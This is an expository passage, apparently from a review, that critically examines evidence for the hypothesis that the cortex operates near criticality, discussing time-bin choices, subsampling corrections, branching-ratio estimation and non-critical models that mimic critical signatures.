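Imaging also lets researchers measure how far correlations extend in space. For *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality*, Rajpal, Stefens and colleagues (2026) made ten recordings from eight awake mice. Each recording covered thousands of neurons in a window at least 3 millimetres wide. Correlations extended over several millimetres and were stronger when the mice watched moving stripes than when no stimulus was shown.

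Long-range correlations are necessary for criticality but not sufficient, as Sipling and colleagues stress. Rajpal and colleagues estimated the correlation length by fitting an exponential decay towards a constant background. This fit assumes a characteristic distance, which an infinitely large critical system would not have. The increase during stimulation is also ambiguous, because a stimulus can make distant neurons fire together even if they don't influence one another.

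### The meta-analysis by Hengen and Shew

By 2025 there were enough positive and negative reports to compare systematically. Shew told Middlebrooks that a literature search had found about 3,000 papers. About 320 remained after one-by-one screening, and Shew believes these are all the papers with experimental evidence on the question. Shew and Hengen have published the list as a spreadsheet.

The review *Is criticality a unified set-point of brain function?* includes a meta-analysis of 143 datasets from papers published between 2003 and 2024, and attributes the field's long controversy to "a simple methodological choice that has no bearing on underlying dynamics".

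That choice is almost certainly the width of the time bin. In *Low-dimensional criticality embedded in high-dimensional awake brain dynamics*, Fontenele, Sooter and colleagues (2024) classified every case they could find in which researchers had looked for criticality in awake animals at the level of single neurons. Of the 23 cases, 10 were positive and 13 negative. The positive ones all used bins wider than about 10 milliseconds, and the most strongly negative ones used bins of about a millisecond. Shew's laboratory had made the same argument from a smaller comparison a year earlier.

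A good reason to distrust the narrow bins is that their width depends on how many neurons are recorded. Many researchers set the bin to the average interval between events, a rule Beggs and Plenz developed for field potentials. If 200 neurons each fire three times a second, they produce 600 spikes a second, so the rule gives a bin of less than 2 milliseconds. Recording 400 such neurons would halve the bin, although nothing in the brain had changed. Theory also predicts that a critical system's most distinctive fluctuations are slow, so an analysis confined to milliseconds could miss them.

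Fontenele and colleagues made 19 recordings from the motor cortex of four awake mice that were free to run or rest on a wheel. Each recording included up to 247 units, which were single neurons or small groups that the electrodes could not separate. With 50-millisecond bins, avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws and satisfied the crackling relation.

They then used principal component analysis, which breaks the activity down into patterns shared across neurons and ranks them by how much variance they explain. In one recording with 208 units, the first five patterns alone reproduced the power laws, and the other 203 did not. Across all the recordings, removing the first few patterns was usually enough to shorten the power law to less than 1.5 orders of magnitude, and it never took more than 13. The first five patterns explained little of the variance in very narrow time bins and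 much more once the bins exceeded about 10 milliseconds.

When Fontenele and colleagues discarded a random half of the units, the combined activity in the leading patterns still had an average correlation above 0.8 with the original, so a handful of neurons could not account for this result. They conclude that cortex is critical in a few slow, widely shared patterns and desynchronised in the rest. If so, researchers on both sides had correctly described part of the activity.

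The comparison of 23 cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The 13 negative cases came from only six papers. Most of the positive cases used wide time bins because their instruments, typically calcium imaging, could not resolve faster activity, so the effect of bin width is hard to separate from the effect of the instrument. A fairer test is to analyse the same recordings at several bin widths.

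If a result changes with bin width, that does not show that the wide bin gives the correct answer. A slow influence from outside the recorded network would also be most visible in wide bins and appear in a few patterns shared by many neurons. Adding datasets to a meta-analysis cannot resolve this ambiguity, because they all share it.

The location of the boundary is also unclear. The coefficient of variation in the mice stayed between 0.35 and 0.55, whereas the 2019 study placed the critical point near 1.4. Fontenele was lead author on both studies, and both relied on avalanches and the crackling relation. Differences in how they defined avalanches may explain the discrepancy, or cortex may have more than one critical regime. In either case, a good fit to the crackling relation does not identify a particular boundary.

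### Repetitive behaviour

Hengen regards decades of experiments on trained animals as the strongest empirical argument against criticality. When a rat presses a lever for the 25,000th time, its brain activity repeats with a fixed structure in space and time, so it is not scale-invariant. In the interview with Middlebrooks, Hengen argued that the hypothesis should predict this, because a brain needs criticality to search for new solutions but can move away from it to replay one it has already found. Hengen compared this to a professional basketball player taking a familiar shot, and said that the rat's brain returns to criticality as soon as the rat leaves the lever.

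Hengen's view agrees with simulations in which simple tasks gain nothing from criticality, but the evidence from recordings is mixed. In *Maintained avalanche dynamics during task-induced changes of neuronal activity in nonhuman primates*, monkeys continued to show avalanches while they performed a task. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that the avalanche sizes deviated from a power law unless the time bins were adapted to the changing activity. The result could therefore count for or against Hengen's view, depending on whether one thinks adapting the bins corrects a distortion or hides a real deviation. In Fontenele and colleagues' mice, avalanche statistics were unrelated to how long an animal spent running, but running on a wheel is not really an overtrained skill.

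### Whether a recording could refute the hypothesis

If brains may leave criticality whenever a task is familiar, a negative result from a trained animal no longer counts against the hypothesis. Proponents have similar explanations for other negative results. For example, narrow time bins can hide the slow fluctuations. *Is critical brain dynamics more prevalent than previously thought?* uses a model to show that averaging over a whole population can also hide critical activity that exists in only some of its patterns.

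*Second type of criticality in the brain uncovers rich multiple-neuron dynamics* (2019) reports recordings of 155 neurons in the motor cortex of awake macaques. The population as a whole fluctuated only weakly, which would ordinarily suggest that it was not critical. But the correlations between pairs of neurons varied widely, and the paper presents this as the sign of a second critical regime.

Two accepted measures can also give opposite results. Before young ferrets open their eyes, their visual cortex alternates between long silences and bursts of activity. According to Hengen, the bursts look critical in an avalanche analysis, which discards the silences. But d₂, which uses the whole signal, indicates that the cortex is far from criticality, he says. Shew thinks these are different types of criticality and doubts that the early type is useful for processing visual input.

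Each explanation is reasonable, and some are probably right. Together they let researchers reconcile almost any recording with the hypothesis after the fact, particularly since the preferred test has changed. In WashU's *Brain tunes itself to criticality, maximizing information processing* (2019), Hengen called the relation between exponents "the only true signature of criticality". By 2025 Hengen and Shew were promoting another measure, d₂. The field still has no standard protocol, and one of the open questions listed in Erdi and Ribeiro's November 2026 editorial is what would count as definitive evidence.

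The hypothesis can be tested if researchers fix the measure, the bin and the expected result in advance. According to Hengen's account of the rat, d₂ should rise during the practised lever press and fall when the animal walks away. Hengen also says that no system far from criticality can learn unpredictable, complex tasks, so an animal that learned one while its d₂ remained high would be a counterexample. For that test to be useful, researchers would have to agree on a value for "far". The comparison with distance from New York City, which Hengen introduced in the interview and Shew took up, doesn't provide one.

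Hengen has said he "would have to close up shop" if children with higher IQs turned out to be further from criticality than those with lower IQs. The evidence so far suggests the opposite. He said that brain scans of 250 newborns predicted their later IQ from how close their brains were to criticality, and *Critical Dynamics in the Association Cortex Predict Higher Intelligence* uses recordings from scalp electrodes to link closeness to criticality with higher intelligence in typically developing children.

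This prediction could have failed, and it bears on the claim that criticality is good for computation, but it cannot show that intelligence depends on being near a phase boundary. The measures are sensitive to slow, widely shared fluctuations. These could differ between children because of brain maturity, sleep or alertness during the recording, which might also affect test scores. A correlation also doesn't show whether development tunes brains towards criticality because criticality improves thinking. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to change a network's state and see whether its performance also changes.

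## How sampling, time bins and instruments change the result

A recording can look non-critical either because the brain is not critical or because the measurement obscures the signs of criticality. Even the largest recordings of single neurons cover only a small fraction of the cells in a brain area, which is called subsampling. Time bins, thresholds and instruments also alter the data. Researchers can study these effects in simulated networks, where they know whether the network is critical and can choose how much of it to observe.

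### How missing neurons break up avalanches

Suppose an avalanche activates 3, 5, 4, 6 and 2 neurons in five successive time steps. An experimenter who records one neuron in five might count 1, 0, 1, 2 and 0. The zero in the second step splits the avalanche, so the data contain avalanches of size 1 and 3 instead of one of size 20.

Priesemann, Munk and Wibral (2009), in *Subsampling effects in neuronal avalanche distributions recorded in vivo*, measured the effect of observing only some sites in three critical models with 2,500 sites each: a sandpile, a sandpile whose grains go to random sites, and a forest-fire model. With every site observed, avalanche sizes followed power laws and the branching ratio was close to 1. With only 14 or 15 sites observed, arranged like electrodes on a grid, the power laws disappeared and the measured branching ratio was always below 1. In the sandpile and the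 forest-fire model, the power law returned reliably only when they observed about a quarter of the sites, and even then its exponent was wrong.

The spacing of the observed sites in the sandpile also affected the distribution of avalanche sizes. When the sites were two steps apart, large avalanches often swept across all of them, which produced peaks at multiples of the number of sites. At five steps apart, the distribution fell smoothly, as it would in a subcritical system. Field potentials from one of three monkeys had similar peaks, and the sparsely observed sandpile matched all three animals better than the other models did. A sparse recording without a power law can therefore still come from a critical system. But the match is not evidence that the monkeys' brains were critical, because Priesemann and colleagues compared the recordings only with critical models.

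In some cases researchers can correct for the missing neurons. If an experimenter observes each event with probability f, an avalanche of size s leaves about fs observed events. Levina and Priesemann (2017), in *Subsampling scaling*, showed that for large avalanches in a critical system, the observed distribution is the true one with every size multiplied by f. Dividing the observed sizes by f should therefore make the curves for different values of f coincide. The smallest avalanches deviate from the common curve because, by chance, all of their events may go unobserved.

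This collapse fails in a clearly subcritical network. At m = 0.9 the power law holds only up to a size of about 100, so an experimenter who observes 1% of the units sees about one event from an avalanche of that size, which is too few to preserve the shape of the distribution. In a critical network, only the network's size limits the avalanches, and the largest still produce many observed events.

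Levina and Priesemann applied the test to cultures of about 50,000 rat neurons by discarding more and more of the 58 recorded channels. The curves collapsed for mature cultures but not for young ones. They concluded that the networks approach criticality as they develop, and extrapolated the power law from three orders of magnitude in the recordings to six in the whole culture. Their subcritical models had m = 0.9, so the comparison does not show how well the test detects a network only slightly below the critical point.

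The correction also requires each real avalanche to appear as a single observed one. Levina and Priesemann simulated a critical network of 16,384 units and observed 128 of them. Narrow time bins split avalanches and hid the power law. Bins of 32 steps restored it, with the correct exponent of 1.5, and wider bins gave the same result because the model had long pauses between avalanches. The cultures also had such pauses, and their avalanche-size distributions barely changed between bins of 0.25 and 8 milliseconds.

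### Living brains have no long pauses

In a living brain, one avalanche can start before another has ended, and a wide time bin merges them. In *Spike avalanches in vivo suggest a driven, slightly subcritical brain state* (2014), Priesemann, Wibral and colleagues examined 17 spike recordings from awake rats, awake monkeys and anaesthetised cats. The distribution of avalanche sizes kept changing as they widened the bin from 0.5 to 128 milliseconds, and a lognormal fitted best in 16 of the 17 recordings.

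*Spike Avalanches Exhibit Universal Dynamics across the Sleep-Wake Cycle* had already reported lognormal distributions in freely behaving rats. According to Priesemann and colleagues, it attributed the departure from a power law to subsampling. They tested this explanation by simulating networks of 2,500 neurons and sampling 100 neurons from each. With subsampling alone, a critical network resembled the animal data only in time bins of up to a few milliseconds. Adding constant outside input made the avalanches overlap and improved the match in wider bins. The best match also required weaker coupling, with m at about 0.98 or 0.99.

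They also compared how the average ratio between counts in successive bins changed with bin width. The ratio approached 1 in wide bins whatever the network's true state, but at intermediate widths it peaked at about 3 in the critical network and only about 1.4 in the animals. The height of this peak therefore gives some information about the coupling.

Avalanche sizes in field potentials from five human patients followed approximate power laws, but the other measures again suggested a slightly subcritical state. The models had no inhibition and received purely random input, so the comparison shows only which of a few simple models fits best. Unlike the 2009 work, the comparison included subcritical models.

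### Estimating the branching ratio from a few neurons

A more direct method is to estimate m. Let A be the number of active neurons in a time step. Each activates m others on average, and outside input adds h more, so the expected activity in the next step is mA + h. The conventional one-step estimate of m is therefore the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a graph of each step's activity against the previous step's.

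Now suppose the experimenter records a random fraction f of the neurons and counts a active ones. The slope is the covariance of successive counts divided by their variance. Subsampling multiplies the covariance by f². It also multiplies the variance by f², but then adds random variation, because chance decides which of the active neurons are among the recorded ones. The denominator is therefore too large and the slope too small. For counts k steps apart, the slope becomes

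r_k = b·m^k, with b = f² Var(A) / Var(a).

A longer recording doesn't remove this bias. With m = 0.98 and b = 0.1, the one-step estimate of m is 0.098, so the neurons seem to hardly affect one another. If the numbers of activated neurons and of outside inputs follow Poisson distributions, b falls to 0.1 when the experimenter records about 0.4% of the neurons.

In *Inferring collective dynamical states from widely unobserved systems*, Wilting and Priesemann (2018) corrected the estimate by calculating the slope at many lags. Subsampling multiplies the slope by the same factor, b, at every lag, so it lowers the whole curve without changing its rate of decay.

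| Lag k | All neurons, m = 0.98 | Subsampled, m = 0.98 and b = 0.1 | All neurons, m = 0.098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 0.960 | 0.096 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | 0.817 | 0.0817 | less than 0.000000001 |
| 50 | 0.364 | 0.0364 | effectively 0 |

The last two columns agree at a lag of one step and differ greatly after that. Between lags 10 and 50, the subsampled slopes fall to 0.446 of their lag-10 value, so the estimate of m is the fortieth root of 0.446, which is 0.98. This multistep estimator therefore recovers m without requiring the size of the network, the number of recorded neurons or b.

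Wilting and Priesemann checked the method on measles, which spreads from person to person much as activity spreads between neurons. The one-step and multistep estimators gave the same value for Germany's case reports, which are nearly complete. When Wilting and Priesemann randomly discarded cases, only the one-step estimate fell.

In spikes recorded from rat hippocampus, cat visual cortex and monkey prefrontal cortex, the multistep estimates of m ranged from 0.963 to 0.998, with a median of 0.984, and activity persisted for between 100 milliseconds and 2 seconds. For 50 neurons in the cat, the one-step estimate was 0.271 and the multistep estimate 0.984. For single neurons, the one-step median was 0.057 and the multistep median 0.954.

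### The reverberating regime

Wilting and Priesemann call this state "reverberating" because input echoes through the network for a few hundred milliseconds. It lies between independent firing, where a disturbance vanishes at once, and criticality, where it could persist indefinitely. A network in this state can combine inputs over time while staying some distance from runaway activity. Priesemann and colleagues had suggested that a slightly subcritical state might also process information faster and leave a safety margin against epilepsy. These advantages are plausible, but an estimate of m does not show that the brain benefits from them.

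A stronger argument for the model is that it can predict quantities other than the one it was first fitted to. In *Between perfectly critical and fully irregular*, Wilting and Priesemann used it to predict how individual circuits respond to very small disturbances and how much of their activity comes from outside.

At m = 0.984, one extra spike leads to a cascade of about 60 spikes on average, so the result is compatible with criticality if the term includes nearby states. Wilting and Priesemann reject exact criticality and argue that brain areas contain too many neurons for finite size to explain the gap between 0.984 and the critical value of 1. They acknowledge that the quasicritical hypothesis could fit their results.

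### What can mislead the multistep estimator

The estimator measures how long activity persists, and the value of m calculated from that time depends on the assumed length of a time step. A persistence of 200 milliseconds gives m = 0.995 with 1-millisecond steps, 0.98 with 4-millisecond steps and 0.951 with 10-millisecond steps, so the distance from m = 1 varies about tenfold.

Changes in outside input are a more serious problem. If input drifts during a recording, counts far apart in time remain correlated, and the slopes level off above zero. A simple exponential fitted to them can then give an m too close to 1. Wilting and Priesemann excluded recordings with such an offset. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* describes software that plots the average activity in each trial, which can expose a drift.

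Experiments with repeated stimuli need a different method because the input changes in every trial by design. *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data* (2022) describes a version of the estimator for such data, and *Characterizing spreading dynamics of subsampled systems with non-stationary external input* (2020) focuses on the same problem.

Some changing inputs leave no offset. Suppose neurons never activate one another but share an input whose correlation with its own past decays exponentially, with a time constant of 200 milliseconds. Their slopes also decay exponentially, and with 4-millisecond steps the estimator gives m = 0.98, although the true value is zero. We therefore cannot tell from an exponential decay whether connections within the recorded network sustain the activity. This error makes a network seem closer to criticality than it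 is, so the brain could be further from the critical point than the reverberating model implies.

### Recovering a critical exponent with wider bins

Other researchers use subsampling to argue for criticality. They start from the exponent γ, which is 2 for a critical branching process but usually well below 2 in recordings of single neurons.

In *Parabolic avalanche scaling in the synchronization of cortical cell assemblies*, Capek, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) simulated a critical network of a million excitatory and inhibitory neurons. When they sampled only 0.1% of the neurons, the measured γ fell well below 2, and widening the time bins brought it back to 2. A wide bin can bridge the gaps that unobserved neurons leave in an avalanche. They also raised the number of spikes required in each bin so that background firing would not join unrelated avalanches.

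When the same procedure was applied to calcium images of 200 to 300 neurons in the frontal cortex of awake mice, γ reached 2 at eight frames per bin, or about 180 milliseconds. Values were similar in the areas that process touch and vision. Shifting each neuron's activity by a random amount of time removed the effect, so it depended on correlations between neurons.

The recovered value, γ = 2, applies only to short avalanches. In the frontal cortex, Capek and colleagues calculated it from avalanches lasting one to four bins, a narrow range for establishing a power law. For longer avalanches, γ stayed close to 1 at every bin width. The team attributes this difference to large avalanches spreading beyond the imaged area. In support of this, imaging a larger area extended the range where γ = 2 to avalanches of about 5 seconds.

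Keshav Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) studied the simulated network further in *The recovery of parabolic avalanches in spatially subsampled neuronal networks at criticality*. The procedure still worked when they observed 1,000 of the million neurons, but not when they observed 100. A high threshold had the same effect as observing fewer neurons, because both remove the parts of an avalanche in which few neurons are active. Requiring 3,000 spikes per step in the whole network was equivalent to requiring three in a sample of 0.1%.

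The crackling relation still failed with wide bins. As the bins widened, the size exponent τ fell from above 1 to below it. At τ = 1, the denominator of (α − 1)/(τ − 1) is zero and the predicted γ becomes infinite. With narrow bins and a high threshold, the relation held approximately even though γ had fallen to about 1.3. Good agreement with the crackling relation therefore doesn't show that the exponents are correct, which matters because the evidence for criticality in many recordings relies on that agreement.

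### Whether wider bins can create false criticality

The two groups draw opposite conclusions from the same problem, so it matters whether wide bins would also give γ = 2 in a network that is not critical. In simulations, Srinivasan and colleagues varied g, the strength of inhibition relative to excitation, and wide bins gave γ = 2 only when g was close to its critical value of 3.5. They estimate that a network that gives this result is within 0.05 (1.4%) of the critical value.

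That tolerance is larger than it sounds, because a 1.4% increase in g reduces the net effect of an average spike by 10%. Four fifths of the neurons are excitatory and one fifth inhibitory, so the net effect is proportional to 0.8 − 0.2g, which is 0.10 at g = 3.5 and 0.09 at g = 3.55. The 10% reduction corresponds roughly to m = 0.9. A network with m = 0.98 would have g = 3.51, well within the tolerance. By this rough calculation, the recovery of γ = 2 and the multistep estimate of 0.98 may describe the same state.

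The controls were also limited to sub- and supercritical versions of one model and data shuffled to destroy the correlations. Neither represents neurons that share a smoothly varying input. A smooth signal is shaped like an inverted parabola near a peak. If the peaks have similar curvature, an excursion above the threshold that lasts twice as long is four times as high and has eight times the area, so γ = 3. Including the activity below the threshold gives a value between 1 and 3. A γ near 2 over a short range could therefore arise without a critical point.

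Capek and colleagues obtained values close to 2 under both definitions of size, which counts against the simplest version of this explanation. Srinivasan and colleagues add that models with slow shared influences typically have γ near 1, but they did not test how wider bins affect such models. Until someone does, using wide bins is a reasonable correction for a network already known to resemble their model, but the results are weaker evidence that the cortex is such a network. Hengen and Shew's argument that narrow bins explain the negative results in their meta-analysis has the same gap.

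### Bins and calcium imaging in coarse-graining analysis

The exponents from coarse-graining analysis also depend on the measurement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement effects on critical scaling in neural systems*, simulated 1,024 neurons that respond to ten shared, slowly changing signals. They analysed the same 20,000 seconds of activity in different ways, so any change in the results came from the analysis.

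They first widened the time bins from 0.01 to 10 seconds. This raised the variance exponent, which describes how the variance of a cluster's activity grows with the number of neurons in it, from 1.32 to 1.51. It lowered the free-energy exponent from 0.84 to 0.71, where free energy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the whole cluster is silent. Both exponents would be 1 for independent neurons. Wider bins average out the randomness of individual spikes, so shared signals become more prominent and the neurons seem more strongly correlated. Meshulam and colleagues' variance exponent of about 1.4 for the mouse hippocampus is within the range produced here by changing only the bin width.

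Li and colleagues then simulated calcium imaging. A fluorescent indicator brightens after a spike and fades over hundreds of milliseconds, and its response is not proportional to the number of spikes. With bins of 0.1 seconds, the variance exponent was 1.46 for the true spikes and 1.33 for the fluorescence. Deconvolution, which estimates the spikes from the fluorescence, raised the exponent to 1.43, but at the highest noise level it failed for 319 of the 1,024 neurons.

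The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix were more sensitive. Each eigenvalue is the variance of one pattern of activity shared across a cluster, and in a scale-invariant system the eigenvalues should fall as a power of their rank. Even with little noise, calcium imaging raised the exponent of this power law by 0.15 to 0.2, and deconvolution removed only a little of the error. Added noise lowered the exponent but made the power law appear to fit better, because it flattened the part of the curve that deviated most from a power law.

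These errors occurred even though the ranking of correlations between pairs of neurons barely changed, so checking those correlations is not enough to rule the errors out. The errors were also about as large as the differences reported between brain areas. They would probably be larger in real recordings, because Li and colleagues' deconvolution method assumed the same kind of calcium response that they had simulated.

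### Fitting power laws to eigenvalues

Even with perfect measurements, the eigenvalue exponent is hard to estimate. Researchers usually fit a straight line to a log-log plot of eigenvalue against rank and choose by eye where the power law ends. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Power Laws in Empirical Eigenvalue Spectra*, tried this on artificial data with a true exponent of 0.625. The fitted exponent ranged from 0.63 to 0.73 depending on where they placed the cut-off, yet the line always appeared to fit well.

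They instead applied Clauset and colleagues' procedure, which chooses the cut-off automatically, to the eigenvalue distribution. If the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^(−q), the number of eigenvalues larger than λ is proportional to λ^(−(q − 1)). That number is the eigenvalue's rank, so the rank exponent is 1/(q − 1). For example, a density exponent of 2.6 corresponds to a rank exponent of 0.625.

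In simulations, estimates for clusters of 128 neurons became stable only when the whole recorded population had at least 512 neurons and the recording lasted about 150 times as long as the timescale of the shared signals. For signals that change over two seconds, that is five minutes. With less data, the test could reject a power law even in a model that approaches a power law as the data increase. Wider time bins raised the exponent here too.

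The usual way of forming clusters caused another bias. It merges the most strongly correlated neurons first, so clusters formed early have different eigenvalues from those formed late. Starting each merger from a randomly chosen neuron greatly reduced the difference.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 11 recordings of spontaneous activity in mice. Four were compatible with a power law, six narrowly failed the test and one clearly deviated. Six of the 11 recordings had fewer than 512 neurons, so some of the failures may reflect too little data. The four passes don't confirm a power law, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the fit with a lognormal or any other alternative. The test also treats eigenvalues as independent draws, but the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix depend on one another, so the p-values are only approximate.

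## Systems known not to be critical that pass the tests

A test for criticality needs a negative control, a system that should fail because it is not critical. Simulations can supply one, since the modeller sets the parameters and can check that no phase transition is nearby. Several of these non-critical simulations pass the tests researchers apply to recordings.

### Independent neurons with a shared firing rate

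Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, started with the Brunel network, a standard model of cortex. In this network, 80% of the neurons are excitatory and 20% inhibitory, and each receives connections from a random tenth of the others. When inhibition dominates and outside input is too weak to sustain firing, activity comes in bursts at irregular intervals, each spreading until it triggers a wave of inhibition and stops.

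They simulated 1,000 neurons in this state, with inhibitory connections five times as strong as excitatory ones (g = 5). Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws with τ = 1.42 and α = 2.11, close to the values for a critical branching process. Both distributions passed Clauset and colleagues' test with p-values of about 0.99, and the avalanche shapes collapsed onto one curve. Thirty parameter settings chosen at random within the same state gave similar exponents. Yet the network showed no critical slowing down. It returned to its usual pattern within a few milliseconds of a disturbance, and recovery slowed sharply only near the border with continuous firing.

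Touboul and Destexhe then replaced the network with 2,000 unconnected neurons. The neurons fired independently but shared one firing rate, which followed a random walk with a pull back towards zero. All the neurons were silent whenever the walk was negative. The exponents, τ = 1.47 and α = 1.9, were again close to the critical values, and the avalanche shapes again collapsed onto a single curve.

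The power law for durations comes from mixing. Suppose the shared rate changes so slowly that it stays constant during an avalanche, and let x be the probability that every neuron is silent in a given time bin. An avalanche of T bins requires a silent bin, T active bins and another silent bin, which has probability x²(1 − x)^T. At any fixed rate, long avalanches are therefore exponentially rare. But the rate drifts, so a recording contains a mixture of many exponentials. If the population is large and all the relevant rates are equally likely, the average is

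P(T) ∝ ∫₀¹ x(1 − x)^T dx = 1 / [(T + 1)(T + 2)].

The population's total rate is −ln x, so equal steps in the rate correspond to dx/x, which cancels one factor of x. For long avalanches, the result is a power law with α = 2, the same exponent as in a critical branching process.

Long avalanches mostly occur when the rate is high, so they have more spikes per bin as well as more bins. Under the same assumptions, if spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the mean size of an avalanche lasting T bins is (T + 2)(1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T + 1)).

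| Duration T (bins) | Frequency relative to T = 1 | Mean size (spikes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 22 | 24 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,717 | 428 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 167,167 | 6,499 |

As avalanche duration increases from 10 to 100 bins, mean avalanche size grows about 18-fold, which corresponds to γ = 1.25. From 100 to 1,000 bins, γ is 1.18. Recordings usually give values between 1.1 and 1.3, so unconnected neurons can reproduce this exponent too. Touboul and Destexhe's approximation for slow rates gives γ = 1.5, and their simulation, in which the rate also rose and fell during avalanches, gave 1.4.

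Neither of Touboul and Destexhe's models satisfied the crackling relation. In the Brunel network, the relation predicts γ = 2.64 from τ and α, but the measured value was 1.50. For the independent neurons, the predicted value was about 1.9 and the measured value was 1.4. Touboul and Destexhe therefore proposed using the relation to distinguish critical systems from those that only appear critical.

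They also simulated the field potential that an electrode would pick up from 5,000 neurons. The durations of avalanches in its peaks followed a power law with an exponent near 3/2, whether the neurons fired in bursts, fired continuously or fired independently at a constant rate. Many of the positive reports rely on avalanches in field potentials, which could not distinguish between these cases.

### The crackling relation as a safeguard

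Fontenele and colleagues relied on the crackling relation in their 2019 study of rats under urethane. They fitted power laws from the smallest avalanche up to a cut-off, checked that the power law fitted better than a lognormal, and then tested the relation. In *Is There Sufficient Evidence for Criticality in Cortical Systems?* (2021), Destexhe and Touboul applied the same procedure to the Brunel network and the independent neurons.

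Destexhe and Touboul ran 200 simulations and fitted 32,000 distributions with various cut-offs. The power law fitted better than the lognormal every time. For a region of cut-off values, the exponents were also statistically compatible with the crackling relation, so the procedure would have classified both models as critical. They judged compatibility with a t-test on 14 simulations, to match the sample size in the original study. A test on so few cases can miss moderate discrepancies, but that is a weakness of the procedure they were checking.

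They concede that in very large systems, the relation should fail for the tails of the distributions, which contain the largest avalanches. This prediction depends on their estimate of γ for slow rates. It also helps little with recordings, because experimenters have to cut off the tails. In the 2019 study, the upper limit on duration was as low as 15 to 25 bins. Yu agrees that there is no clear evidence that the relation is either sufficient or necessary for criticality in the brain.

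The control does not explain why, in the rats, the exponents fitted the relation only at an intermediate level of synchrony. Destexhe and Touboul did not test whether their models reproduce that pattern.

False positives like these weaken the evidence for criticality, but they are not evidence against it. Suppose a brain area is as likely to be critical as not, and a critical one would pass the tests 90% of the time. If only 10% of plausible non-critical systems also pass, a pass raises the probability of criticality from 50% to 90%. If 80% of them pass, it raises the probability only to 53%. The true percentage is unknown, because the simulations show only that some non-critical systems pass, not what share of the plausible ones do. Destexhe and Touboul also regard the question as open, although they consider an explanation without criticality the simplest.

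### Several slow inputs

Mia Morrell, Ilya Nemenman and Audrey Sederberg found a non-critical system that satisfies the crackling relation more readily. In *Neural criticality from effective latent variables*, they simulated 1,024 unconnected neurons. Five latent variables, unobserved influences shared by the neurons, drifted slowly and independently. Each neuron responded to each variable with its own random strength, positive or negative.

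In the main example, τ was 1.89 and α was 2.11. The crackling relation then gives γ = 1.24, which matches the fitted value. The same kind of model can reproduce the coarse-graining results from the mouse hippocampus, and a similar mechanism can explain Zipf's law, another proposed sign of criticality.

Mixing explains the power laws here too. The population is mostly silent at some values of the latent variables and almost always active at others, so as the variables drift, they produce a mixture of short and long avalanches. The modeller does not need to tune any parameter precisely, because the variables sweep through a range of values. Scaling disappears only if the neurons are so excitable that activity never stops, or so unresponsive that all avalanches are small.

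The drift does have to be slow. With a time constant of 5,000 steps, or 15 seconds if a step lasts 3 milliseconds, five variables gave a fitted γ of 1.27 and a predicted γ of 1.25. A single variable with the same time constant did not even produce a power law for sizes. Morrell and colleagues suggest that because the neurons respond randomly, only the combined strength of the five variables matters, and it acts like a single, slower variable. A lone variable also removes the drive from every neuron at once whenever it changes sign and passes through zero, while five independent variables are rarely all near zero together.

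One variable was enough once its time constant exceeded about 10,000 steps. With the variable held constant for 10,000 steps at a time, the fitted and predicted values of γ typically differed by less than 0.1, almost regardless of the other parameters.

The model's values of γ, between 1.1 and 1.3, match most recordings. Its size exponent, τ, matches less well: it ranged from 1.9 to about 2.5, but was close to 1.5 in the anaesthetised rats and in Sooter and colleagues' awake mice. In this form, the model cannot account for all the recordings that look critical.

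A strict test can sometimes detect such a system. Clauset and colleagues' test narrowly rejected the power law for sizes in a five-variable simulation with 58,787 avalanches. But it accepted the power law for durations in a one-variable simulation, even though that distribution was further from a power law, because the fit used only the longer avalanches and so had fewer data.

In the model, signs of criticality also do not guarantee useful computation. Some networks that satisfied the crackling relation transmitted a lot of information about the latent variable, and others transmitted little.

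### Where a shared influence could come from

Morrell and colleagues leave open whether the latent variables are inputs from other brain areas or arise from activity within the recorded network. The second possibility offers a defence of the criticality hypothesis, because a network near a critical point produces its own slow fluctuations. For a branching process with 4-millisecond steps to sustain fluctuations that last 15 seconds, the branching parameter m would have to be about 0.9997. An experimenter who fitted a latent-variable model to such a network could mistake the network's critical fluctuations for an external input. But sensory stimuli and an animal's physiological state also vary slowly, and neither requires a critical point to do so.

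In *Disentangling the critical signatures of neural activity* (2022), Mariani, Nicoletti and colleagues tried to separate the effects of shared input from those of interaction. They recorded field potentials from four anaesthetised rats with 220 electrodes spanning all layers of the barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. The avalanches satisfied the crackling relation, with a predicted γ of 1.47 and a fitted γ of 1.46. The correlation length also grew in proportion to the size of the part of the array they analysed, as it should at a critical point.

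In a model by Mariani and colleagues, random noise disturbs each unit, and one slowly changing variable sets the strength of the noise for all units. Without any connections between units, the model's avalanches followed power laws with τ = 1.60 and α = 1.77 and roughly satisfied the crackling relation, with a predicted γ of 1.28 and a fitted γ of 1.21. Correlations did not extend even to the neighbouring electrode. When the researchers added connections calculated from the correlations in electrode recordings, the avalanche exponents hardly changed, but the correlation length grew with the size of the array. They conclude that shared input can produce avalanches, while long-range correlations come from interactions.

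Part of this separation is built into the model. The shared variable changes the size of each unit's fluctuations but not their direction, so it cannot make two units rise and fall together. A stimulus that excites many neurons at once would make them rise and fall together even if they did not interact. The model's match to the measured correlations was also not an independent test, because Mariani and colleagues had used those correlations to calculate the connections. The correlation result is therefore weaker than the avalanche result, which shows that avalanches may contain almost no information about interactions in the recorded tissue.

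In a more realistic version of the model, an unrecorded population of neurons supplied the shared input. Power laws appeared whether or not that population was at a critical point. Avalanches in one brain area could therefore result from criticality in another area, or occur without criticality anywhere.

### Beggs's replies

Beggs (2022), in *Addressing skepticism of the critical brain hypothesis*, accepts that very simple processes can pass the usual tests. Beggs simulated a random walk of two billion fair coin tosses, stepping up for heads and down for tails, and reflected the negative excursions so that every excursion counted as an avalanche. The exponents were τ = 1.32, α = 1.49 and γ = 1.50. They satisfied the crackling relation to within 2.9%, and the avalanche shapes collapsed onto a single curve. The theoretical exponents of a random walk satisfy the relation exactly.

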